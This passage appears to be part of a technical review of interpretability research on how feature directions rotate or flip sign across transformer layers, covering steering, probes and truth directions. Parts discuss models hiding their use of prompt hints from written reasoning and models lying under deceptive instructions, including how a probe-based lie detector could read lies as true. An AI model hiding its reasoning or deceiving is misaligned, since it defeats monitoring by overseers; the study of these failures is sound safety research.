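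### Measured turns in 29 models

Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured how far difference-in-means directions turn across layers for 17 concepts in 29 base models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, giving 493 concept-model pairs. Henry is an independent researcher, and the work is a preprint whose second version withdraws several claims from the first. Four of the concepts bear directly on safety: deception, exfiltration (getting data out of a system without permission), authorization and threat severity. Refusal is not included, and most of the other concepts are general properties of text, such as negation, sarcasm and formality.

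For each concept, Henry used about 250 pairs of sentences, one that expresses the concept and one that does not, and took the difference in means at the final token of every layer. A separation score divides the length of this difference by the spread within the two groups:

S(l) = ‖dₗ‖ / √(½(tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋))

Here Σ₊ and Σ₋ are the covariance matrices of the two groups, and the trace tr adds up the variances of all the coordinates. The score rises and falls with depth. Henry divides the network into zones with one peak each, separated at the low points between peaks. Henry then compares the direction at each zone's first layer with the direction at its last. On average, a concept has 2.21 zones per model.

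The mean cosine between a feature's direction at the start of a zone and its direction at the end was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees. The cosine was below 0.5 in 91.5 percent of the pairs and below 0.1 in 15.4 percent. Model averages ranged from 0.103 in GPT-2 to 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B. All 17 concepts, including the four related to safety, averaged well below 0.5, and the directions for formality and credibility turned least. The cosines are absolute values, so a complete reversal would count as no turn.

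The directions are still much more similar than two random directions, which typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

Estimation error could also lower the cosine. To check this, Henry split the sentence pairs into halves and estimated the same layer's direction from each half. The two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970 across seven models, but only 0.760 in an eighth, Gemma 2 2B. This check used the layer where separation peaks, and the first layer of a zone is noisier. If the errors at two layers are independent, noise multiplies the true cosine by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the agreements between independent estimates at each layer. If the direction had not turned and noise alone lowered the cosine to 0.285, an agreement of 0.97 at the end of the zone would imply an agreement of only about 0.08 at its start. Henry did not measure the agreement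 there but considers it unlikely that noise explains the whole gap, and this calculation supports that view.

The choice of starting point is a bigger problem for the interpretation. Because the zones cover the whole network, the first one begins at the model's first layer, where the final token has passed through only one attention block and has had little chance to gather information from the sentence. Later zones begin where separation is at a low point. Some of the measured turn must therefore come from a strong difference replacing a weak one that may have had little to do with the concept. The formula for θ predicts large turns when ‖dₗ‖ is small, as it is at these starting points.

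The average cosine also depends on how finely the method divides the network. A direction can turn further across a zone with more layers, and the cosine has a correlation of −0.53 with the number of layers. Weighting every zone equally, instead of every pair of a concept and a model, raises the mean from 0.285 to 0.342. The sharpest turn at any single layer is a steadier measure, because it hardly depends on zone length. One minus the cosine averaged 0.380 for that turn, which means a cosine of 0.62. To turn a direction that far by adding only a perpendicular difference, a layer has to add one about a quarter longer than the difference already present.

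The data for two safety-related concepts have had problems. Human raters accepted only about 63 percent of the ratings for deception, because many sentences meant to lack deception expressed its opposite. The deception direction therefore contrasts deception with its opposite instead of with neutral text. About 72 percent of the exfiltration pairs originally had swapped labels, which Henry corrected before repeating the extraction for the second version.

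### Whether the direction settles at a special layer

Henry's method takes the direction at the last layer of a zone as the concept's "settled" direction. This can be checked by comparing it with the direction one layer later. Of 1,091 zones, 493 end at the model's last layer and so can't be checked this way. In the other 598, the mean cosine was 0.828, and only about half exceeded 0.85. If the next layer's addition is perpendicular to the existing difference, a cosine of 0.828 means the addition is about two-thirds as long, so "settled" overstates how stable the direction is. The mean rose from 0.814 for the shallowest zones to 0.905 for the fourth in order of depth, although the last figure comes from only 12 zones. The additive picture predicts such a rise as the accumulated difference grows.

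If settling mattered, the layer just after a zone should be a better place to intervene than the layer where separation peaks. Henry tested this by ablating the concept's direction at one layer or the other and measuring how much separation remained at the final layer. Ablating after the zone worked better in 341 of 493 pairs (69.2 percent). But the layer after the zone is always at least as deep as the peak, and a later ablation leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept.

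Henry therefore compared the layers after the zones with control layers at similar depths, chosen without regard to settling. The layers after the zones did better in 263 of 493 pairs (53.3 percent), which is indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.456). The controls are imperfect, because a zone that ends at the last layer has no layer after it, and in 453 pairs at least one control came from inside a zone. Even so, Henry concludes that the earlier advantage was an effect of depth.

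The ablations show that the separation depends on these directions. Removing one reduced the final-layer separation by 66.3 percent on average, compared with 0.07 percent for a random direction. This excludes the 21 pairs in which removal did not reduce separation, nearly all of them in GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium. Henry planned a test of behaviour but has not run it, so it is unknown whether removing a direction would also change the text the models write.

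A smaller experiment covered 42 cases in three models where a concept had more than one zone. Ablating only the earlier zones' directions reduced the separation at the last zone in 37 of them, so the late difference depends partly on the early one. In all 26 cases from Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 XL, ablating all the zones together removed less separation than the best single ablation. One possible explanation, which Henry also considers, is that an early ablation changes what later layers write, which turns the later direction away from the one Henry had stored. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, ablating all the zones together removed more separation than the best single ablation in 13 of 16 cases.

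### What becomes of a vector added at one layer

The same arithmetic applies to steering. If an experimenter adds a vector v to the activation hₗ, the shift at the next layer is

v + [fₗ(hₗ + v) − fₗ(hₗ)]

The first term is v itself, which the residual stream carries forward unchanged, and the second is the layer's response to v. With v = dₗ, the shift equals the next layer's direction dₗ₊₁ only if the response equals gₗ. That would hold if the layer's output were a linear function of this one activation, plus a constant. In a real model, attention also brings in information from earlier tokens. Those tokens differ between harmful and harmless prompts, but adding a vector at one token does not change the tokens before it.

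There appears to be a conflict among three studies of what happens to such a vector. None of them concerns a safety-related feature.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train steering vectors that improve a model's mathematical reasoning. Each run trained one vector at one layer. Vectors at many different layers gave similar gains in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. A simple explanation would be that a vector added at an early layer turns into the later layers' vectors as it passes through the network. To test this, the researchers ran each model with and without an early vector and recorded the shift it caused at every later layer.

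Within a short distance of the injection, the shift in activations was already nearly orthogonal to the vector trained at the later layer. In Qwen, the shift was still fairly consistent across tokens. The cosine between a token's shift and the average shift was at least 0.8 one layer after the injection and above 0.3 everywhere. This cosine compares tokens within one layer, so it does not give the angle between the shift and the vector originally added.

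The near-orthogonality is weak evidence that a feature's direction has turned, because the vectors trained at different layers may have different effects. In Qwen, the last layer's vector mostly raises the probability that an answer begins with "To", and appending "To" to the prompt gave about three-quarters of that vector's gain. Unlike a difference in means, which is computed from the same contrast at every layer, a trained vector is optimized for whatever effect increases reward at its layer.

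The shifts also converge by the end of Qwen, where the average shifts from any two injection layers before the last had a cosine of at least 0.75. Later layers can therefore turn dissimilar additions into similar final states. The angle in the middle of the network still mattered somewhat, because when Sinii and colleagues required the vectors trained at layers 14 and 15 to be orthogonal to the original ones, neither performed as well.

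In *Stories in Space* (2026), Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues steered how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct rated the emotions in short stories, such as how happy a story was on a scale from 0 to 10. They trained linear probes to predict the ratings from activations, then added the probes' weights as steering vectors. When they steered one layer, the probe readings changed at that layer, but the change disappeared after a few layers and the ratings stayed the same. When they steered layers 7 to 14 together, the effect lasted to the output. They conclude that later layers correct the intervention.

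But they also report that a difference-in-means vector worked when added at a single layer. If later layers restored the original level of happiness, they should have cancelled this vector too. Adding the probe weights at a layer necessarily raises the probe reading there, whether or not the model uses that direction. The reading could then disappear at later layers because the probe direction has turned away from the added vector, or because some layer removed the vector. Comparing the two kinds of vector at equal length, and tracking the added vector as well as the probe readings, would help decide between these explanations.

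Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether the model continues to depend on the added vector. They used simple language tasks, such as putting verbs into the past tense or translating English words into Spanish. The prompt contained ten worked examples with the answers shuffled, so that it no longer demonstrated the task. At an early layer, they added a vector built from correct examples, which restored much of the correct behaviour. They then subtracted the same vector at a later layer, leaving only the accumulated responses of the layers in between.

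In all fourteen cases examined, the task-specific effect disappeared unless the subtraction came late. The earliest block at which much of the effect survived ranged from 22 to 24 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 18 to 25 in Llama 3.1 8B. The early layers' responses were evidently not enough by themselves to sustain the behaviour. However, those responses may have already partly cancelled the vector, in which case subtracting the full vector would overshoot and push the model in the opposite direction.

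These results are more compatible than they seem. The total shift at a later layer is v + R, where v is the original vector and R is what the intervening layers add in response. Shih and colleagues remove v and find that R alone does not suffice. Sinii and colleagues find that v + R bears little resemblance to a vector trained separately for that layer. Bigelow and colleagues measure v + R along a probe direction and find that the reading fades. All three results can hold if v persists but R is large enough that v + R resembles neither the later layer's trained vector nor its probe direction.

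The length of the vector probably also matters. In Shih and colleagues' main comparison, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical difference between activations on shuffled and correct prompts in Qwen, and 26 times as long in Llama. Both models normalise activations before each block, which limits how much a block's output can grow as the vector gets longer. A very long vector should therefore keep its direction better than a short one. When Shih and colleagues shortened their vectors to the length of the typical difference, the effect fell to less than 2 percent of what they obtained by replacing the activation at every remaining layer. This was too small to show whether vectors of that length persist in the same way.

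Replacing the whole activation at one layer with the one from the correct prompt also had almost no effect. This is expected given the missing attention term, because the final token receives the right value only once, while later layers keep adding information from the shuffled examples.

### Different estimators give different directions

A probe's weight vector can point in a different direction from the difference in means at the same layer, and the two may also turn by different amounts between layers.

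Suppose the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts is (3, 4) at two successive layers. The second layer adds only variation unrelated to harmfulness, which raises the second coordinate's variance within each group from 1 to 16 and leaves the first coordinate's variance at 1. If both groups are normally distributed with the same variances and their coordinates vary independently, the best linear classifier divides each coordinate of the difference by its variance. The weights are then (3, 4) at the first layer and (3, 0.25) at the second, so the probe turns by 48 degrees (a cosine of 0.66) even though the difference in means stays the same.

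*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares difference-in-means directions with those from logistic regression, a standard way to train a linear probe. Bajwa and Poesio tested both on deception, sycophancy and awareness of high stakes in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To make steering comparable, they scaled every vector so that a strength of 1 moves the average activation without the behaviour to the average activation with it.

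Logistic regression was better for detecting deception and high stakes, while difference in means was better for steering them. The pattern was reversed for sycophancy, which Bajwa and Poesio attribute partly to the data. The best layer for steering could also come well before the best layer for detection, so probe accuracy may be a poor guide to where to steer. When Bajwa and Poesio steered several layers together, they computed a new direction for each one, so they didn't have to assume that a single direction fits them all.

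The examples used to define a feature can matter even more. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies risk-taking, which is safety-related in any system that acts on a user's behalf. It uses nine methods to build directions for risk-taking in four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Some methods use descriptions of a risk-taking personality, and others use the model's own choices in two gambling-like tasks.

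The directions built from personality descriptions changed how the models answered questionnaires about risk in 31 of 40 tests, but changed their choices in the tasks in none of 40. The directions built from the models' own choices changed behaviour in all 16 tests but only weakly affected the questionnaire answers. Within a layer, the directions that changed questionnaire answers were nearly orthogonal to those that changed behaviour. Their effects were also almost independent. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed the directions of one kind from a vector of the other kind, the vector kept 92 to 102 percent of its effect.

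If one researcher extracts a "risk-taking" direction from descriptions at layer 12 and another extracts one from choices at layer 20, we would expect a low cosine between them even if neither direction turned from layer to layer. Measuring how much a direction turns requires using the same estimator and the same examples at every layer, as Henry does.

The construction mattered much less in one safety-related case. A model that explains its reasoning step by step may rely on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it, which makes the written reasoning less reliable for monitoring. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to make models acknowledge such hints. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion or a grader's note.

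The steering vectors were built in four ways. The first took the difference in means between reasoning that mentioned the hint and reasoning that did not. The second used template sentences in place of the model's own reasoning. The other two adjusted the vector by gradient descent until the model favoured a chosen text, which in one case did not refer to any particular hint.

Steering reliably increased acknowledgment of hints only in the largest model, Gemma 3 12B. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, all four vectors raised the acknowledgment rate by between 0.24 and 0.28. The first two vectors had a cosine of 0.80 in that model. Nguyen and colleagues also found that, with the difference-in-means vector, the share of hint-following answers that didn't acknowledge the hint fell from 31 to 5 percent on MMLU, while the model followed hints about as often as before. Acknowledgment rose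 less on other questions, by 0.10 on the BBH reasoning puzzles and 0.07 on graduate-level science questions.

Nguyen and colleagues found that how well a vector worked depended mainly on the questions they applied it to, and hardly at all on the questions they built it from. But they chose a separate layer for each combination of questions and hint, using probes that had overfitted their training data. The differences between sets of questions may therefore be partly due to differences between layers.

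### Whether layers share coordinates

Computing the cosine between a feature's directions at two layers means assuming that the two vectors can be compared directly, without the explicit map between layers that Yao and colleagues call for.

A transformer's layers share the same coordinates because the residual stream adds each layer's output to the previous activation, coordinate by coordinate. The equation dₗ₊₁ = dₗ + gₗ depends on this. Relabeling the coordinates of one layer alone would require adding a conversion step to the network. Shih and colleagues' experiment also relies on shared coordinates, because they cancel an effect by subtracting the original numbers many layers after adding them.

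A feature can change direction between layers even when the coordinates stay the same, as in the quarter-turn example. Simple copying would leave the feature along dₗ, while the layer actually puts it along dₗ₊₁. On this reading, the cosine between the two directions measures how far the feature departs from simple copying, so the missing map is not an objection to using it.

The objection also concerns the size of the angle. Shared coordinates are enough to tell whether two vectors are parallel, but the angle between them also depends on the units of each coordinate. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal. Doubling the first coordinate throughout the network, and adjusting the weights to compensate, turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6.

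In Llama and Qwen models, fewer changes of coordinates leave the computation unchanged. These models divide each activation by its root-mean-square size, which is proportional to its length, before passing it to a block. Doubling one coordinate would change that length and therefore the computation, but rotating the whole stream would not. Since rotations also preserve cosines, the ordinary cosine is well defined in these models.

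Cosine similarity may be a poor guide to how a direction affects later layers. Each layer's weights amplify some directions and shrink others to almost nothing. Two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.95 can have quite different effects if the next layer amplifies the difference between them.

Behavioural tests avoid this problem because neither a probe's accuracy nor a change in behaviour depends on the choice of units. An experimenter can take a direction from layer 10, try it at layer 20 as a probe on new prompts and as a steering vector, and compare it with layer 20's own direction. The results of such tests can differ greatly from the cosine comparison. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 3 12B, the vector built from BBH came from an early layer and did not align with the vectors built from the other two sets of questions, yet it also increased acknowledgment on those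 questions.

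## When a direction changes sign between layers

If a feature's direction turns by more than 90 degrees between two layers, its cosine with the earlier direction becomes negative. A probe carried over from the earlier layer then gives harmful prompts lower scores, on average, than harmless ones. A steering vector carried over the same way pushes activations towards the wrong side. Pan and colleagues observe in a single sentence that some of their directions occasionally flip between layers, but they give no data and do not name the directions or layers.

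The sign changes may come from the software, which can return either a singular vector or its negative. They may also be real reversals, in which a layer moves harmful prompts to the side that harmless prompts occupied before. Or the direction may stay the same while its relation to the feature varies by prompt, so that it classifies some prompts correctly and gives others the opposite label. Which explanation is right affects how a direction can be used at more than one layer.

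### The arbitrary sign of a singular vector

The singular value decomposition that gives Pan and colleagues their directions q does not fix the signs of those directions, because reversing q together with its output vector p leaves the matrix W − I unchanged. The two-dimensional example that introduced the method had

W − I = [0.24, 0.32; −0.18, −0.24] = 0.5 × pqᵀ, with p = (0.8, −0.6) and q = (0.6, 0.8)

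Reversing both vectors leaves all four entries of the matrix unchanged. For example, the top-left entry is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24 before the reversal and 0.5 × (−0.8) × (−0.6) = 0.24 after it. The harmful prompt A, at (8, 2), projects to 6.4 on q and so moves 3.2 along p. After the reversal, it projects to −6.4 on −q and so moves −3.2 along −p, which is the same movement.

Suppose fine-tuning changes two neighbouring layers in exactly this way, and the software returns q for one layer and −q for the other. The cosine between the two vectors is −1, even though the feature is the same in both layers.

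*A Consistently Oriented Basis for Eigenanalysis* (Damask, 2019) describes the same problem for analysts who repeat a decomposition as new data arrive. The signs of the vectors that standard routines return can depend on the hardware, the software and small changes in the data. If the analyst uses these vectors in a regression, the fitted weights change sign between runs even when their sizes stay the same. A model's layers form a similar sequence of related matrices. If the routine chose signs at random, the direction would appear to flip between about half of all pairs of neighbouring layers. Flips would be occasional if the routine usually treated similar matrices alike.

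One remedy is to choose each layer's sign so that its vector has a positive cosine with the previous layer's vector. This makes the signs consistent but would hide any real reversal. Damask draws a related distinction between consistent and correct orientation, and notes that determining the correct one requires information from outside the decomposition.

In a language model, an experimenter can use labels or behaviour to fix a direction's sign, choosing the sign for which harmful prompts have the higher average projection or the sign for which adding the vector makes refusal more likely. A flip between layers counts as a finding only if it remains after the sign has been fixed at both layers. The labels must also match what the direction responds to. A direction that responds to fictional framing, for example, needs prompts with and without that framing, because their harmfulness may be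 unrelated to it. If the two groups of prompts hardly differ along the vector, even a sign chosen from labels is close to random.

Pan and colleagues do not describe such a step. Their relevance scores cannot supply the sign either, because they start from squared projections. They also report that refusal becomes less common as the projection onto the dominant direction increases, so the positive end of that vector points toward compliance. This suggests that some vectors kept whatever sign the software gave them. Arbitrary signs are therefore the simplest explanation of the flips, and the remark about them is not evidence that refusal itself reverses.

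### What a layer must write to reverse a feature

A real reversal is possible, and the rule dₗ₊₁ = dₗ + gₗ shows what it takes. As before, gₗ is the difference between the layer's average outputs on harmful and harmless prompts, and a is the signed length of its part along dₗ. Taking the dot product of both sides with dₗ gives

dₗ·dₗ₊₁ = ‖dₗ‖² + dₗ·gₗ = ‖dₗ‖ (‖dₗ‖ + a)

This is negative only if a is less than −‖dₗ‖, so the layer has to write a component opposite to the existing difference and longer than it.

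In the four-prompt example, the difference in means is (3, 4), which has length 5. Harmful prompts project to 6.4 on the unit direction (0.6, 0.8), and harmless prompts project to 1.4. Suppose the next layer leaves the harmless prompts' activations unchanged and adds the same vector to the activations of both harmful prompts.

| Vector added to harmful prompts | Its length | Projection of harmful prompts | New difference in means | Cosine with the old one |
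|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2.4, −3.2) | 4 | 2.4 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 |
| (−3, −4) | 5 | 1.4 | (0, 0) | undefined |
| (−4.8, −6.4) | 8 | −1.6 | (−1.8, −2.4) | −1 |

An opposing vector of length 4 shrinks the difference between the harmful and harmless averages without changing its direction. At length 5, the two averages coincide. Only a vector longer than 5 moves the harmful prompts past the harmless ones and makes the old direction rank all four prompts backwards.

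A real layer would also write something perpendicular to the existing difference. With b for the length of that part, the cosine between the old and new directions is

(‖dₗ‖ + a) / √((‖dₗ‖ + a)² + b²)

If a is −8 and b is 4 in the example, the cosine is −0.6. The perpendicular part doesn't affect whether the sign changes, but it keeps the new direction from being the exact opposite of the old one.

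This condition is hard to meet because a layer's output rarely points directly opposite to the existing difference. If gₗ has a cosine of −0.2 with dₗ, it must be more than five times as long as dₗ to reverse the sign. Reversal is easiest at layers where the groups barely differ, which are also the layers where the direction is least meaningful.

Several layers can reverse the direction together, in which case the condition applies to the sum of what they write. If they all write along the same line in small steps, the feature becomes almost unreadable along that line halfway through. They can also rotate the direction through a right angle first, as in the quarter-turn example, where the separation between harmful and harmless prompts never shrinks. An experimenter can distinguish these two routes by tracking the length of the difference as well as its cosine.

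Many common measures would miss a sign reversal. Henry's cosines are absolute values, so they cannot show one. The subspace overlap that Ponkshe and colleagues computed squares every entry, which also removes the sign. Ablation gives the same result for either sign, because removing the component along u is the same operation as removing the component along −u.

Testing an earlier layer's probe on a later layer's activations avoids this problem. The usual metric is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for perfect ranking, 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a perfectly reversed ranking. If later layers have only erased the component the probe measures, the AUROC falls to about 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the order has reversed. Pan and colleagues do not report this test for their refusal directions.

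### Neighbouring layers that oppose each other

In many models, layers routinely write vectors that oppose those written by earlier layers. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what each layer adds to the residual stream for about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. For every pair of layers, they computed the cosine between the two additions and averaged it over the tokens.

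In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers wrote vectors with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, with values as low as −0.4. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. Vectors from layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or had positive cosine similarity. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show this pattern.

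Patrawala and colleagues compared these values with two null models. In the simpler one, both layers write independent random vectors. Their cosine then averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.016, so a cosine of −0.1 is more than six standard deviations below zero. But real layers may restrict their outputs to a few favoured directions, which makes large cosines more likely. The other null model allows for this by drawing independently from each layer's actual outputs. A typical case of opposition is still about three standard deviations from what this model predicts.

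Both null models assume that the two layers act independently, but rejecting them does not show that one layer responds to the other, since both might, for example, react to the same earlier information. Patrawala and colleagues found good evidence of a direct response by scaling one layer's addition from zero to twice its normal value before passing the result to the next layer. The next layer's opposition grew nearly linearly with the size of the addition. When they removed the addition altogether, the next layer sometimes wrote a vector with a positive cosine to the missing one, as if replacing part of it.

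The opposition also develops during training. OLMo 7B, whose developers have published intermediate versions, showed no consistent sign of it 5 percent of the way through training. It appeared by 21 percent and grew stronger afterwards.

None of this means that features reverse. With a cosine of −0.2 and additions of equal length, the later layer cancels only a fifth of what the earlier one wrote. The effect on the accumulated sum is smaller still. Suppose that every layer writes a vector of length 1 that has a cosine of −0.2 with the previous layer's vector and is perpendicular to all the others. After ten layers, the sum has length

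√(10 − 2 × 9 × 0.2) = √6.4 ≈ 2.53

The eleventh layer's vector has a component of only −0.08 along the sum before that layer. That component would have to be below −2.53 to reverse the sum's direction. The sums before and after the eleventh layer have a cosine similarity of 0.93.

Another reason opposing additions need not reverse a feature direction is that the direction depends only on how additions differ between groups of prompts. Patrawala and colleagues compared whole additions on single tokens. Suppose that one layer writes (10, 1) on harmful prompts and (10, 0) on harmless ones, and the next writes (−5, 1) and (−5, 0). The two layers' additions have a cosine of −0.96 on harmful prompts and −1 on harmless ones. Yet each layer adds (0, 1) to the difference in means, so both reinforce the feature even though they have opposite signs in the first coordinate.

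In a further experiment, Patrawala and colleagues examined which parts of an addition the next layer cancels. Near a given activation, a layer's response to a small added vector v is approximately Jv, where J is the layer's Jacobian, so the vector becomes v + Jv. They examined the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of J's symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2. If v is an eigenvector of this matrix with eigenvalue λ, the layer multiplies the component along v by 1 + λ. An eigenvalue of 0.5 strengthens the component by half, an eigenvalue of −1 removes it, and only an eigenvalue below −1 would reverse it.

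For neighbouring layers that opposed each other, the researchers took the fifty eigenvectors along which the earlier layer's addition was largest. These accounted for a little over 15 percent of the addition's variance. Their eigenvalues clustered around −1 and around 0.5, so the later layer cancelled some parts of the addition and strengthened others. For neighbouring layers without opposition, the eigenvalues clustered around 0. A cluster around −1 indicates cancellation rather than a change of sign, although eigenvalues slightly below −1 would leave a small component pointing the other way.

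A layer can also cancel a feature along one direction while turning it toward another. In the quarter-turn example, the layer's Jacobian is [−1, −1; 1, −1] and its symmetric part is [−1, 0; 0, −1], so both eigenvalues of the symmetric part are −1. Yet the layer moved the difference between harmful and harmless prompts to a perpendicular direction without shrinking it. We therefore cannot tell from these eigenvalues whether a layer erases a feature or turns it.

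Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit the context. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones. Consistent with this, opposition was more common on tokens whose meaning depends on their surroundings. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 31 pairs of neighbouring layers, the cosine fell below −0.1 in an average of 12.4 pairs for a line break and 7.6 pairs for the word "sustainability". But they did not test the hypothesis directly or study refusal or any other safety-related feature.

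If the hypothesis is right, a direction found at a single layer may represent a tentative result that the next layer removes. This problem would be more common than reversal, because the removed component need not reappear with the opposite sign.

### Truth directions and the word "not"

Researchers have found that truth probes can give consistently backwards readings because of the form of the statement rather than the layer. A probe trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" can fail on statements that contain "not". *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains this failure with two directions.

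They collected true and false statements on six topics, including the locations of cities and the meanings of Spanish words, and added a negated version of each. They then modelled the activation at a statement's last token as

activation ≈ μ + τG + τsP

Here μ is the average activation for statements with the same topic and form (affirmative or negated). The number τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and s is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. G is the general truth direction, which points from false to true for both forms. P is the polarity-sensitive direction, which points from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. Both G and P were estimated by least squares.

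In these data, the product τs is 1 for "Paris is in France", which is true and affirmative, and for "Paris is not in France", which is false and negated. It is −1 for "Paris is in Australia" and "Paris is not in Australia". P therefore tracks whether the city is in the named country, regardless of negation.

At layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, G separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with AUROCs close to 1 on topics left out of the fitting. P also scored close to 1 on affirmative statements but close to 0 on negated ones. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families.

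The model equation also shows when a probe will misread negated statements. For affirmative statements, the difference between the true and false averages is 2(G + P), so a difference-in-means probe trained on them points along G + P. For negated statements, the difference is 2(G − P). Its dot product with the probe direction is

(G + P)·2(G − P) = 2(‖G‖² − ‖P‖²)

The probe ranks negated statements correctly if G is longer than P and backwards if G is shorter, whatever the angle between them.

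In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) measured how much of the truth-related variance in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct each of the two directions explained. They found that the balance between them changes with depth.

| Layer | General direction G | Polarity-sensitive direction P |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.1 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
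| 16 | larger | smaller |

If these shares are a fair guide to the squared lengths of G and P, a probe trained on affirmative statements should rank true and false negated statements in the wrong order at layer 7, do little better than chance around layer 12, and rank them correctly in later layers. The results were close to this. From layer 4 onward, such probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements about cities. At layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, but by the middle layers they did well on both forms. The formula is only a guide here because Poulis and colleagues trained their probes by logistic regression, which doesn't generally give the difference in means.

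A small example shows why the truth direction need not have reversed between layers 7 and 16, even if it looks that way. Let G be (1, 0) and P be (0, 2) at an early layer, and let G be (2, 0) and P be (0, 1) at a late one. If we leave out μ, a probe trained on affirmative statements has direction (1, 2) at the early layer and (2, 1) at the late one.

| Statement | Early activation | Early reading | Late activation | Late reading |
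|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1, 2) | 5 | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Affirmative, false | (−1, −2) | −5 | (−2, −1) | −5 |
| Negated, true | (1, −2) | −3 | (2, −1) | 3 |
| Negated, false | (−1, 2) | 3 | (−2, 1) | −3 |

The affirmative directions at the early and late layers have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, and so do the two negated directions, so neither direction reverses between layers. The cosine between the affirmative and negated directions within a layer does change sign, from −0.6 at the early layer to 0.6 at the late one. A probe trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements would point along G and classify all the statements correctly at both layers.

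The early layers may thus represent whether a city and a country belong together before the model has taken the "not" into account. Poulis and colleagues say instead that early probes capture the polarity of the sentence. Word association is the better explanation, because polarity alone could not separate true affirmative statements from false ones. Poulis and colleagues also conclude that the two-dimensional structure at layer 12 is a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of truth.

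They also computed cosines between their truth probes at all pairs of layers. The labels fix each probe's sign, so a negative cosine would be meaningful. For simple factual statements, they describe the early probes as pointing in different directions and the late ones as similar to each other, with a sharp transition in the middle layers. In this pattern, the direction rotates and then stabilizes rather than flipping sign.

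The choice of layer may also explain some of the differences between models. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements in eight Llama models and tested them on negated ones, counting an AUROC above 0.5 as success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B and all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Bao and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater model capability.

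But they tested each model at only one layer, which for Llama 3.1 8B was layer 12. G and P explain equal shares of the variance at around that layer, so the formula predicts mixed results across topics. A later layer might have given better results in that model, and perhaps in the weaker ones. The threshold of 0.5 also counts a barely useful probe as a success and doesn't distinguish guessing from consistently reversed predictions.

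Poulis and colleagues found that a probe could separate correct from incorrect sums, such as "37 + 15 = 52", only at much later layers than it could separate true from false simple facts. At layer 12, the AUROC for these sums was about 0.65. Statements that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany, also became readable late. At layer 25, a probe trained on statements about two cities scored only 0.57 on the five-city statements, while a probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82. The score of 0.57 is close to chance, so the two-city probe failed to transfer. If the direction had reversed, the score would have been well below 0.5.

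### Deceptive instructions and added context

An instruction to lie is another input that could change a direction's sign. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge factual statements as true or false. One prompt told the model to be honest, one was neutral, and one told it to be deceptive and judge the statement incorrectly.

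Some models followed the deceptive prompt much more than others. On affirmative statements, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 97 percent with the honest prompt to 10 percent with the deceptive one. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy fell from 98 to 16 percent, but Qwen 2.5 7B's fell only to 79 percent and Mistral 7B's to 92 percent. Long and colleagues analysed the activations of the Llama and Gemma models at the last token before the answer.

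Linear probes predicted the model's answer, "True" or "False", with all three prompts. Accuracy peaked around layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma. Long and colleagues infer that the model preserves its knowledge of the facts and changes its answer at a later stage. They cannot establish this from the probes, because they trained a separate one for each layer and prompt, to predict the model's answer rather than whether the statement was true. When a model lies almost every time, a direction that predicts "True" could be the ordinary truth direction with its sign reversed, or a different direction that represents the planned answer.

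A better test would be to train a probe on the truth of statements with the honest prompt, then apply it unchanged to the same statements with the deceptive prompt. An AUROC near 1 would mean that the direction still tracks the truth while the model lies, and an AUROC near 0 would mean that it tracks the answer the model is about to give. A value near 0.5 would suggest that the deceptive prompt moves the information elsewhere. An AUROC near 0 would be the worst result for a lie detector that relies on this direction, because the detector would classify the model's lies as true.

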